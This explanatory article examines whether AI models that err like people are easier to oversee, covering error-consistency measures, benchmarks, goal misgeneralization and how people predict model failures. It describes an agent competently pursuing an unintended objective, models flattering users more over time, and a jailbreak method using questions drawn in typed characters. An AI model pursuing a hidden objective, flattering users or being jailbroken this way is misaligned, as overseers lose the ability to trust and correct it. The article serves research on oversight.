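# Human-like failures in AI models: an aid to oversight or false reassurance

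## What it means for a model to fail like a human

A human-like error is a mistake by an artificial intelligence (AI) model on a task where people also tend to err, or a mistake of a kind a person could make. An alien error is one that a competent person would almost never make, such as failing an easy task straight after solving a hard one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make both. Although they learn from vast amounts of human writing and answer in fluent prose, their abilities do not follow the order of difficulty a person would expect. Such abilities are called "jagged", a word the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies to systems that can write working code but go wrong in a longer project through a simple error.

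Whether a model fails like a human matters most to overseers, the people who review its work or behaviour and can correct or stop it. Some researchers hold that a model is easier to oversee when its mistakes resemble human ones, because people have long practice in expecting and correcting those. Others reply that people check familiar-looking behaviour less, and that such behaviour is weak evidence of what the model will do in untested situations. They disagree partly because "human-like" covers several properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

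### Four kinds of likeness

A model can resemble people in the location of its errors, meaning that it does badly on the questions that people do badly on. The form of the errors is a separate property. A pupil who adds two fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms makes a mistake that any teacher would recognize, and a model could make the same mistake on a problem that no pupil gets wrong. A third property is what accompanies an error, such as hesitation, a hedge or an "I don't know", which in people often warns the listener. The last is the model's general manner, including its tone, its politeness and the way it sets out reasons. Users notice this likeness first because they see it in every answer, right or wrong, but they can't tell from manner alone where the errors are.

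A question that circulated online early in 2026 shows that these properties don't always occur together. A Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026), which is wrong because the car has to be at the car wash. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then put the question to each model ten times for the software company Opper. Thirty-three models never chose driving, and five chose it every time. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose driving.

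The models' error, recommending walking to the car wash, resembles a human one in form. A person in a hurry might apply the rule that short trips are for walking without asking what the trip is for, and more than a quarter of the people polled gave the same answer, perhaps for the same reason. The models are less like people in where they fail, since most people got the question right and most of the models never did. The failing models also showed little hesitation. They gave brisk reasons about fuel and the environment, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that one might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, then chose walking anyway. Their manner, however, was entirely human. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a reply that praises the question, remarks that it is trickier than it sounds, and recommends walking.

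A model can reach a right answer through an error unlike a human's. Sonar, a model from Perplexity, correctly chose driving on its first run, but its stated reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. On ten further runs it produced the same essay but chose walking each time.

Wunderlich had expected far more people to choose driving. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this kind of expectation "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains the term as the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Calling an error alien therefore requires data on how people perform the same task, not just the surprise of whoever spotted the error.

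In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that, across hundreds of puzzles, people and models made similar kinds of errors but differed in where they made them. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. For every wrong answer, the researchers had a language model propose small edits to a correct solution program, and kept only the edited programs that reproduced that exact answer. This worked for about half of the human errors and for 51% to 63% of the errors of the models they tested. Among the errors reproduced this way, people and models both simplified the rule and settled for rules that fitted only some of the examples. Most often, both tied a step to the wrong feature, for instance by picking the rightmost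 shape when the rule called for the rarest.

But people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The correlation between their success rates, puzzle by puzzle, was only 0.30 to 0.34 (1 would be perfect agreement), while the correlation between models was 0.49 to 0.82. An overseer who knew how people go wrong on these puzzles would recognise many of the models' mistakes but would expect them on the wrong puzzles. The evidence that the mistakes take similar forms is also limited, because the method captures only errors that are a few edits from a correct solution, and the other half of the errors may be less like human ones.

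### Failures of ability and failures of objective

The failures described so far are failures of ability, in which a model pursues the right objective but makes mistakes. In a failure of objective, the model competently pursues a different one. A model's objective here means what its behaviour is in effect directed at, which may differ from what its trainers intended.

In goal misgeneralization, a model whose behaviour looked right in training competently pursues an unintended objective in new situations. This can happen because more than one objective fits the training behaviour, and these objectives lead to different behaviour only when circumstances change.

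*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The experimenters rewarded an agent in a simple game for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it could not use. If its abilities had failed, it would have moved around clumsily and collected little.

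The two failures call for different remedies. A better understanding of how its surroundings work should help an agent that is getting lost, but it may only make an agent with the wrong goal pursue that goal more efficiently. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that pursuing the wrong goal competently might be the more dangerous failure, since a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

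*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) observes that telling them apart is often hard in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) offers the criterion that the model must have the abilities the intended goal requires in the new setting, and it counts an ability as present if a little tuning would bring it out. The car wash example shows how much this criterion leaves to judgement. Wu and colleagues wrote 1,145 similar questions, each with an impossible step hidden among distracting numbers, and selected the ones that models got wrong (so their failure rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use). When they asked again without the misleading task, the models could often supply the missing common sense. Some had noticed the problem the first time. GLM-5.1 still went along with the impossible request in 86.2% of the cases in which it had recognised the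 trap.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven open models on varied wordings of the same puzzle. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the stated goal had smaller effects in no consistent direction. This suggests that the models often have the relevant knowledge but answer according to the distance. Their behavior could be described as a botched attempt to help someone wash a car, or as a competent answer to a question about short trips. The first description is more natural, and Wu and colleagues found that a short added prompt removed much of the problem, which suggests a lapse more than a settled aim, though a single transcript is compatible with either description.

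### The case for human-like errors

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made the best-known version of the case in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (January 2025). They start with how well societies have adapted to human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they repeat a task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterward. Double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts also guard against human error.

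These safeguards work because human mistakes follow patterns. They come at the edge of a person's knowledge, and they cluster, so one mistake in calculus makes another likely. They rise and fall with tiredness and distraction. People also tend to admit ignorance of the subjects they get wrong. According to Schneier and Sanders, language models' errors showed none of these patterns. They were scattered across all subjects, and a model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong, with full confidence in either case. The existing safeguards apply to a model to the extent that it errs as people do. Where it doesn't, someone has to invent new safeguards or make the model's mistakes more human.

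Their argument rests mainly on where errors occur and what accompanies them, because a checker can use these, unlike a friendly manner, to decide where and when to look.

They also concede several similarities between models and people. Small changes in the wording of a request can change a model's answer drastically, but survey researchers see the same thing in people. Models lean towards familiar answers, such as "America" for a question about a more exotic place, which resembles people's habit of judging by whatever comes to mind first. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than its middle. Many of the tricks that get a model to break its rules are ordinary social engineering, such as claiming that the request is a joke. Other tricks would not work on people. One group got models to answer dangerous questions by writing them in pictures made of typed characters.

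Nearly two years later, their description of language models is partly out of date, for example on whether models admit ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, reported in November 2025 that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. In autumn 2026, the model that did best at admitting ignorance on the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, was Gemini 4 Argon. It gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it did not get right, and declined or partly answered the rest. But models differ so widely that each has to be checked separately. In June 2026 arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post citing the same benchmark, put the figure at 28% for GLM-5.2 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

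The errors are also no longer spread so evenly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The exact share reflects the choice of questions, each of which at least one model had already failed, but other evidence also points to weak visual perception. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting tangled loops, the best of six leading models solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1%. An overseer could learn where such errors cluster, but not from experience with people, who seldom fail at these tasks.

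What the overseer learns will also become outdated. According to Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026), Stanford researchers retested 50 widely cited quirks of language models. Almost half had practically disappeared from newer models, on average about 16 months after they were first described. Three had grown stronger, including the tendency to flatter the user.

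The argument still holds after these corrections because it is conditional. If errors are human-like, then familiar safeguards fit. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) give a newer version of it in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They asked leading models to build a web application for practising chess endings in which one move wins. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code but filled the application with illegal positions, although the program had already loaded chess software that could have checked them. A novice programmer would have struggled with the code but would at least have made sure that the endings worked. Mineault and colleagues are concerned with the type of failure as much as the number, and they want models whose failures people can understand, anticipate and correct.

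### The case against

The opposing case has two parts. The first concerns what people do and uses three terms from the study of automation. Trust is a state of mind, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good results. Reliance is the behaviour of using or accepting a system's output. It doesn't always come from trust, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. Scrutiny is the checking a person does before accepting an output.

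Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability justifies, and missing its failures as a result. Automation bias means following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because the system gave no warning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. People may also rely on a system too little, and stop using an aid that would have helped them because it gave too many false alarms.

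Human-like errors may lead overseers to check a model less carefully. An overseer who sees a model make the kind of mistake a colleague would make may check it only where a colleague would need checking, whereas a bizarre error might have prompted the same overseer to read everything. Experiments could test whether people react this way, and researchers have long studied complacency about automation.

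The second part concerns what people conclude. When a colleague makes understandable mistakes, others assume that she is trying to do her job. They are usually right, because they know a great deal about what people want. When a model makes the same mistakes, people are inclined to assume the same, but with much less evidence. During training, any mistake by the key-gathering agent would have looked like a mistake by an agent trying to open boxes. Schneier and Sanders do not address this because their subject is mistakes. Some of the safeguards they list, especially bookkeeping, catch wrongdoing as well as carelessness, but an auditor knows roughly what an embezzler wants, while someone overseeing a model may not know what it is trying to do.

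False reassurance could make a reviewer less alert or lead her to misjudge the model's objective, and either could happen without the other. A reviewer might check every line carefully and still misjudge the objective because every line was fine. Another might have no view about the objective but miss a wrong dosage in a medical summary because the summary read like a good doctor's. An experiment showing that people stay alert would answer the worry about alertness but not the one about the objective.

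### What an assessor has to find out

Someone judging a particular model can first measure its error consistency with people, meaning whether its errors fall on the same items as theirs more often than the accuracy of each would predict. They can then ask whether the model's overseers can predict where it will fail, become more alert after a strange error, keep watching when failures become rare, and check less when the output sounds human and competent. They can also ask which errors the model and its reviewer would both miss.

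The assessor then has to ask how much tests of the model's behaviour leave open about its objective, and whether it helps to reason about the model as one would about a person. If the model has already failed in use, the assessor also has to ask whether it lacked the ability or had the wrong objective. The answers inform the final choice between training the model towards mistakes that people know how to catch and building checks for the mistakes it already makes.

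## Measuring how closely a model's errors match human errors

Two test-takers with the same score may have missed different questions. On SimpleBench, a set of just over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, nine people averaged 83.7% and Anthropic's model Claude Fable scored 81.9%. A typical participant and the model each got between 30 and 40 questions wrong, but the scores don't show whether they missed the same ones. An assessor has to compare the answers question by question to find out whether experience with people will help find a model's mistakes.

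### Human difficulty

The simplest method is to give the same items to a group of people and to the model, then correlate the model's failures with human difficulty, the share of people who get an item wrong. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues found a correlation of this kind, 0.30 to 0.34, on grid puzzles. Running the model several times on each item helps, because its answers can vary and a failure rate gives more information than a single right or wrong answer.

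Difficulty labels from a test's makers can stand in for measurements of how hard people find each question, and they are easier to obtain. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested five language models on 1,384 clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which grades its clues by difficulty. Every model's accuracy fell gently from the easy clues to the hard ones, then sharply on the final-round clues. This might suggest that what is hard for people is also hard for models.

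However, such averages can mislead. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), language models answered French trivia questions and averaged 60% on the beginner level, 52% on the middle level and 48% on the expert level. The researchers then gave five French speakers the questions from the models' six best and six worst topics. The people's scores declined gradually from beginner to expert questions, while the models scored close to random guessing at every level on their worst topics. The researchers suggest that difficulty for a model depends on how much text about a topic its training data contained. The panel was small, but the result is a reason to compute the correlation within each topic as well as overall.

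### Error consistency

While a correlation with human difficulty compares the model with a crowd, error consistency compares two individual decision-makers and corrects for agreement expected by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced the measure by adapting Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's ratings. Error consistency is based only on whether each answer was right or wrong.

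The discount is necessary because two decision-makers who are usually right will usually agree, even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, and their errors are independent, both will be right on a share p₁p₂ of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). So:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both actually got right or both got wrong. Kappa (κ) expresses the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

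κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means the two err on exactly the same items, 0 means their errors overlap as much as independent errors would, and a negative value means they overlap less.

If a person and a model each answer the same 1,000 items and each get 100 wrong, both have an accuracy of 0.9, so their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa then depends on how many errors they share.

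| | 70 errors shared | 10 errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 870 | 810 |
| Only the person wrong | 30 | 90 |
| Only the model wrong | 30 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 70 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Expected agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0 |

With 70 shared errors, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.12 / 0.18, which is 0.67. With 10 shared errors, kappa is zero, because the person fails a tenth of all items and a tenth of the model's 100 errors would fall on those items by chance. Raw agreement is a poor guide here, since 82% sounds high for two decision-makers whose errors are unrelated.

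Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. If one of two equally accurate decision-makers copied some of the other's responses and answered the rest independently, kappa would be the share of responses it had to copy to produce the observed overlap. In the example, a model that copied two thirds of the person's responses would share 70 errors with them.

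This interpretation fails when the accuracies differ, and current models are often more accurate than the people they assist. Suppose the model in the example gets only 20 items wrong, and the person gets all 20 wrong too. Anyone who knew which items that person fails could have anticipated all the model's errors, but observed agreement is 0.92, expected agreement is 0.884, and kappa is only 0.31. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) also points out that kappa necessarily approaches 0 as a model's accuracy approaches 100%. A low kappa for a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its errors differ from human ones. The assessor should report, next to kappa, the share of the model's errors that fall on items people also fail, which is 100% here.

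Kappa estimates are also noisy. To measure the uncertainty, Klein and colleagues redraw the items at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recompute kappa for each draw. Even with 400 items, they found that the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the whole gap between people and machines in the best-known image data. They recommend at least 1,000 items for each decision-maker, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. For comparing people with several models of differing accuracy, they prefer items that people get right half the time, because kappa can then still be read as a share of copied responses. The invented example is at the limit of these recommendations. Its kappa of 0.67 has an interval of about 0.59 to 0.75 by the standard approximation. With 100 items in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.4 to 0.9.

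### The form of the errors

Kappa treats all wrong answers alike, although mistaking a wolf for a dog is a more human-like error than mistaking it for a bicycle. When answers come from a fixed list, an assessor can take the items that both the person and the model got wrong and count how often they gave the same wrong answer. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used this measure, called misclassification agreement, alongside error consistency on distorted photographs. The two measures sometimes diverged. On mildly distorted images, several models chose the same wrong object as people almost as often as people did among themselves, but the set of images they got wrong was less similar to people's. When contrast was severely reduced, people and models tended to fail on the same images but give different wrong answers.

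Another approach sorts errors by whether a person would make them. Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Marina Estévez-Almenzar introduced the term "non-human errors" for decisions that defy common sense, such as confidently mistaking a dog for a cat. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested an image classifier on 37 breeds of cats and dogs and counted an error as non-human if the classifier mistook a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat. The classifier made 4,280 errors on 18,500 images, and 1,843 of them (43%) were non-human by this rule. Its overall accuracy of 76.9% does not distinguish these errors from confusions between breeds of the same species.

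The rule worked less well in medicine. For skin lesions, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates counted any error that confused benign with malignant as non-human. Doctors make such errors too. The researchers acknowledge that people may make some of them, but keep the rule because the errors are harmful. For lesions, then, the rule measures how severe an error is more than how unlike human errors it is. To judge that likeness, an assessor still needs people's answers to the same images.

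Similar-looking errors can have different causes. *The Shared Word* (2026) compared mistakes on Dutch word puzzles in which one answer has to fit several clues. Wrong answers from the best human solver and from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, usually fitted only one or two of the clues. The person left an answer blank when no candidate seemed good enough, while the models did so because they had reached their limit on generated text, mostly by going over the same few candidates. A reviewer would therefore be wrong to read a model's blank as an admission of ignorance, as a colleague's would be.

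### What the measures showed for image models

Most of the evidence on error consistency comes from image recognition. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, which classify images by combining small local patterns. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, it was 0.068, barely above chance.

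More accurate networks did not match human errors more closely on these pictures, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 0.080. A design inspired by the brain did not help either. CORnet-S, which its developers had presented as the best available model of part of the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50, so its errors were much more like another network's than like people's.

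*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) extended the comparison to more than 50 models and released software so that others could add their own. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed those data with proper uncertainty intervals, they still found that people's errors resemble each other's more than they resemble any model's, but most of the differences between models did not hold up. A lead of a few places in such a ranking is therefore not a good reason to choose one image model over another.

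Xu and colleagues sorted the distortions in the same images by how much they hurt human performance. For each of 65 conditions, such as a given amount of blur or noise, they calculated how far people's accuracy fell below their accuracy on undistorted images, then divided that drop by the usual spread on undistorted images. They excluded conditions in which people were only guessing, since agreement there is uninformative. The models closest to people on both mild and severe distortions were early vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP, which learn from images paired with text and are much simpler than today's chatbots. None of them agreed with people as closely as people agree with each other.

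In face recognition, people and automated systems also made different kinds of errors. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) compared two systems with human annotators in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*. According to Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates's summary of this line of work, people mostly went wrong because of bad lighting or awkward angles, while the systems were more prone to mistake two different people for the same person.

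### Current language and vision-language models

Humanity's First Exam is the most informative test for the strongest models of late 2026. Kelly and colleagues at Google put its easy questions to models repeatedly and in close variants. The test measures reliability rather than resemblance to human errors, but because people find the questions easy, a person would probably succeed in most cases where a model fails. For one question, the model must look at a group of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

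The questions come in 136 families of four, each an original and three close variants. The five best models solved every family at least once in four tries, but none solved every family every time. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, at 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues found that, across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families a model solved at least once and the share it solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

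People also make mistakes on easy tasks, so inconsistency alone doesn't make these errors unlike human ones. But the errors are concentrated in visual tasks, which is harder to match with human experience. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% from miscounting objects. Letting the models reason for longer, which is perhaps like asking a person to take more care, helped much less on these questions than on text questions.

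The exam can't show what share of a model's errors are alien, because its questions were chosen to produce alien errors. An original question qualified only if at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four tries and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. The exam would also be poorly suited to computing kappa, because if people get nearly everything right, there are too few human errors to compare with the model's.

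### What a high score leaves open

A model that does well on all of these measures may still produce its errors by a different mechanism than people do. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting methods that go through different steps but return the same list. Similar errors are necessary for concluding that two decision-makers work the same way, but they are not sufficient. This matters to an overseer because two mechanisms that produce similar errors in familiar conditions can produce different ones in new conditions. Xu and colleagues found that convolutional networks' errors were fairly close to people's on mildly distorted images but had almost nothing in common with them under heavy blur or noise. One explanation they offer is that texture and shape usually go together in a picture, so a network relying on texture can give the same answers as a person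 relying on shape until the distortion destroys the texture.

Examining a model's internal activity can distinguish errors that have different causes but produce the same wrong answer. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two small vision-language models to test whether it contained the information needed for the right answer. They estimate that the information was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. In the remaining errors, the model had not picked up the information. Newer models also sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do, according to *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026), which bases this conclusion on the models' scene descriptions.

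A score also depends on which people supplied the human answers. In a later conference paper, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) object that the phrase "human error" suggests a uniformity that hardly exists. The human kappa of 0.331 on the pictures with conflicting shape and texture supports them, since a value of 1 would have meant that everyone failed on the same pictures. It makes sense, then, to divide a model's kappa with people by the kappa that people have with each other, much as Xu and colleagues do with their own scores. For ResNet-50 the result is about a fifth. The choice of people should follow from the purpose of the comparison. If a hospital wants to know whether its existing checks will catch a model's errors in reading scans, it needs the errors of radiologists, because the checks grew up around those. (Whether a reviewer who shares the model's errors will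 notice them is a separate matter.)

Finally, a score on one set of items may not hold on another. Xu and colleagues found that many image models that ranked high on mild distortions ranked lower on severe ones. Even changing how the images are prepared for the model can alter the result, as *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* found with blurring. An assessor should therefore draw the items from the work the model will do, include unusual cases, and score those cases separately.

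*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) illustrates how much unusual cases can matter. Three small open models averaged around 80% accuracy on normal images but only 35% to 37% on images that defied common sense, and the accuracy of proprietary models fell by about 30%. People scored 96% on the same images. Comparing errors only on ordinary photographs would not have revealed that drop.

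## Testing whether people can predict where a model will fail

Human-like errors in a model are useful to an overseer only if they help her predict which of its answers will be wrong. Those who favor human-like errors assume that people predict a model's performance much as they would a colleague's, so they should predict well when the model errs like a colleague and badly when it doesn't. Researchers have tested the first half of this claim directly by asking people how a model would do on particular questions and comparing their predictions with its answers. There is less evidence for the second half.

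### Inferring from one answer to the next

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every question it might face, so people ask it a few, see how it does, and guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this pattern of inference the human generalization function. It is written b(x | x′, f), a person's belief, after seeing how model f answered question x′, that the model will answer question x correctly.

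These beliefs matter because they determine where people use a model. A benchmark tests every model on the same questions, but users choose what to ask, and they ask different models different questions. A model that is at least as good as another on every question can therefore do worse on the questions users ask it.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn before multivariable. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. A user who works out that the first model can do only arithmetic gives it only the arithmetic questions. A user who sees the second model solve multivariable calculus assumes it can also do single-variable calculus, and gives it all three kinds of question.

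| | Questions given | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, arithmetic only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Second model, all three kinds | 300 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Second model, if the user knew about the gap | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

The second model's lower score is not always a worse result, because it still produces twice as many right answers as the first. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, as a wrong dosage might, the user is better off with the first, weaker model. The whole loss comes from the user's mistaken inference, since a user who knew about the gap would have had 200 right answers and no wrong ones.

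To find out how people generalize from a model's answers, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples using questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and mathematics to puzzles designed to be hard for language models. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and collected more of those. People were more likely to revise their estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a right one, with average chances of 46% and 32% according to BERT's predictions.

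They then used BERT's estimates of human beliefs to compare eight language models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. The score for each question was:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the person's belief that the model will succeed, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and α sets how much the wrong ones count. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on a model whenever success seems more likely than not, while an α of 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure first. On a scale where a perfect forecaster would score 1, GPT-4 had the highest score when α was 1 (0.569) and Alpaca the lowest (0.466). When α was 99, the order reversed, with Alpaca highest at 0.392 and GPT-4 lowest at 0.379.

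Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose for them. But the gap between models is small with α at 99. The score then depends almost entirely on how likely people thought a model was to succeed on the questions it went on to get wrong, which works out at a little over 60% for all eight models. The comparison also used only 500 sampled pairs of questions and considered inferences from a single answer. The result is weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the models than for the claim that GPT-4's extra ability did not make its mistakes easier to foresee.

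Some of the failed inferences were from a harder problem to an easier one. After Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, solved a problem about household saving and spending, participants became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. Other failed inferences were between similar problems. The same model kept track of which footballer was playing where after several swaps, then failed on an almost identically worded problem.

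### Expecting a model to find hard problems hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, give a reason for such failures, which they call human projection. People assume that what is hard, easy or similar for a person is so for an AI as well. They also tend to think of performance in a subject as a matter of one general ability, so failing an easy problem looks like stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux express the projection of difficulty as a blend:

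perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0 for someone who judges the AI on its own terms to 1 for someone who treats it exactly like a person.

To test this, they needed problems whose difficulty for humans didn't predict the AI's performance. They measured human difficulty by giving adults 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 answered 82% correctly, against 67% for the average person. Its success was not correlated with human difficulty, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

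In the main experiment, 911 people forecast ChatGPT's answers and 222 others forecast those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant solved ten problems and gave the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the person had solved each one. For every additional ten people in a hundred who got a problem wrong, the forecast fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success rate barely changed with how hard the problems were for people.

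People therefore expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems, where their forecasts averaged about 90%, and too little on the hardest, where they averaged about 65%. Someone who forecast 82% for every problem would have avoided both errors. The overestimate is probably more dangerous for an overseer, because she is likely to skip answers she thinks the model can't get wrong. Forecasts of exactly 100% made up 43% of all forecasts about ChatGPT.

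The coefficient for ChatGPT may be smaller because people expect machines to be better at mathematics, rather than because they only partly project human difficulty onto it. Dreyfuss and Raux give evidence for this from the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people's mathematics. These participants' forecasts about people had a coefficient of -0.35, almost the same as the one for ChatGPT.

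Human difficulty also affected what people learned from a single result. Participants forecast how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem, saw how it had done on a different one, and forecast again. A success raised their forecasts more if the problem they saw was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. Neither reaction made sense for this model, since solving a hard problem was no better a sign of its general ability than solving an easy one. In a field experiment outside mathematics, parents similarly lost more trust in an advice chatbot when its useless answers were ones a reasonable person wouldn't have given.

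People project their preferences onto AI, as well as their sense of what is difficult. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) documents "self-projection", in which people expect an AI to choose what they would choose. Two reviewers with different preferences may therefore expect different behaviour from the same model.

### Presenting the model as a person

Dreyfuss and Raux next tested whether the habit would persist after plenty of feedback, and whether a human-like presentation would strengthen it. Participants made 60 decisions, each time giving a mathematics problem to either a person or an AI and then learning whether the answer was right. Half the problems were "blue" and half were "green". People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the green problems to the AI and the blue ones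 to people. Participants then made one final choice covering ten problems of each colour.

Some participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose sample answers appeared on screen as if someone were typing them. The rest worked with an AI of the same ability that the instructions described, in impersonal language, as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% ended up giving the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The Morgan group was also less likely to choose the best policy (55%, compared with 73%).

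The mistake made a fairly small difference here. The best policy would yield an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20, and giving every question to the AI would yield 13.2, or one-twelfth fewer. The mistake would matter more with a model that did worse on easy problems, or where a wrong answer did real damage.

These percentages come from groups of only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier round with about 150 people in each group, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but no more people chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many participants in that round had misjudged which problems people found hard, so in the second round they labelled the two sets as grade-school and high-school problems. The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, though the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The name,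 logo, typing and wording all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

Of the participants who had Morgan, 55% split the work in the best way, giving the AI only the hard problems. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, someone who projected fully would never settle on this split. She would see the AI beat people at hard problems, credit it with greater ability and give it the easy ones too. But these participants had sixty rounds of immediate feedback and a coloured border showing which kind of problem they faced, advantages that few overseers have.

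### Human-like errors and human-like presentation

The blend formula shows why these results can support both sides of the argument. Subtracting the true AI difficulty from the perceived one leaves the size of the person's misjudgement:

misjudgement = λ × (human difficulty − true AI difficulty)

If the same things are hard for the model as for people, the bracket is zero and projection does no harm, however strong it is. The case for human-like errors is that people seem to project whether or not it is justified, so a model whose errors follow human difficulty should be easier for them to predict. If different things are hard for the model, a human-like presentation that raises λ makes the misjudgement larger. A friendly, talkative assistant whose errors are unlike people's would then be harder to predict than the same model behind a plain interface.

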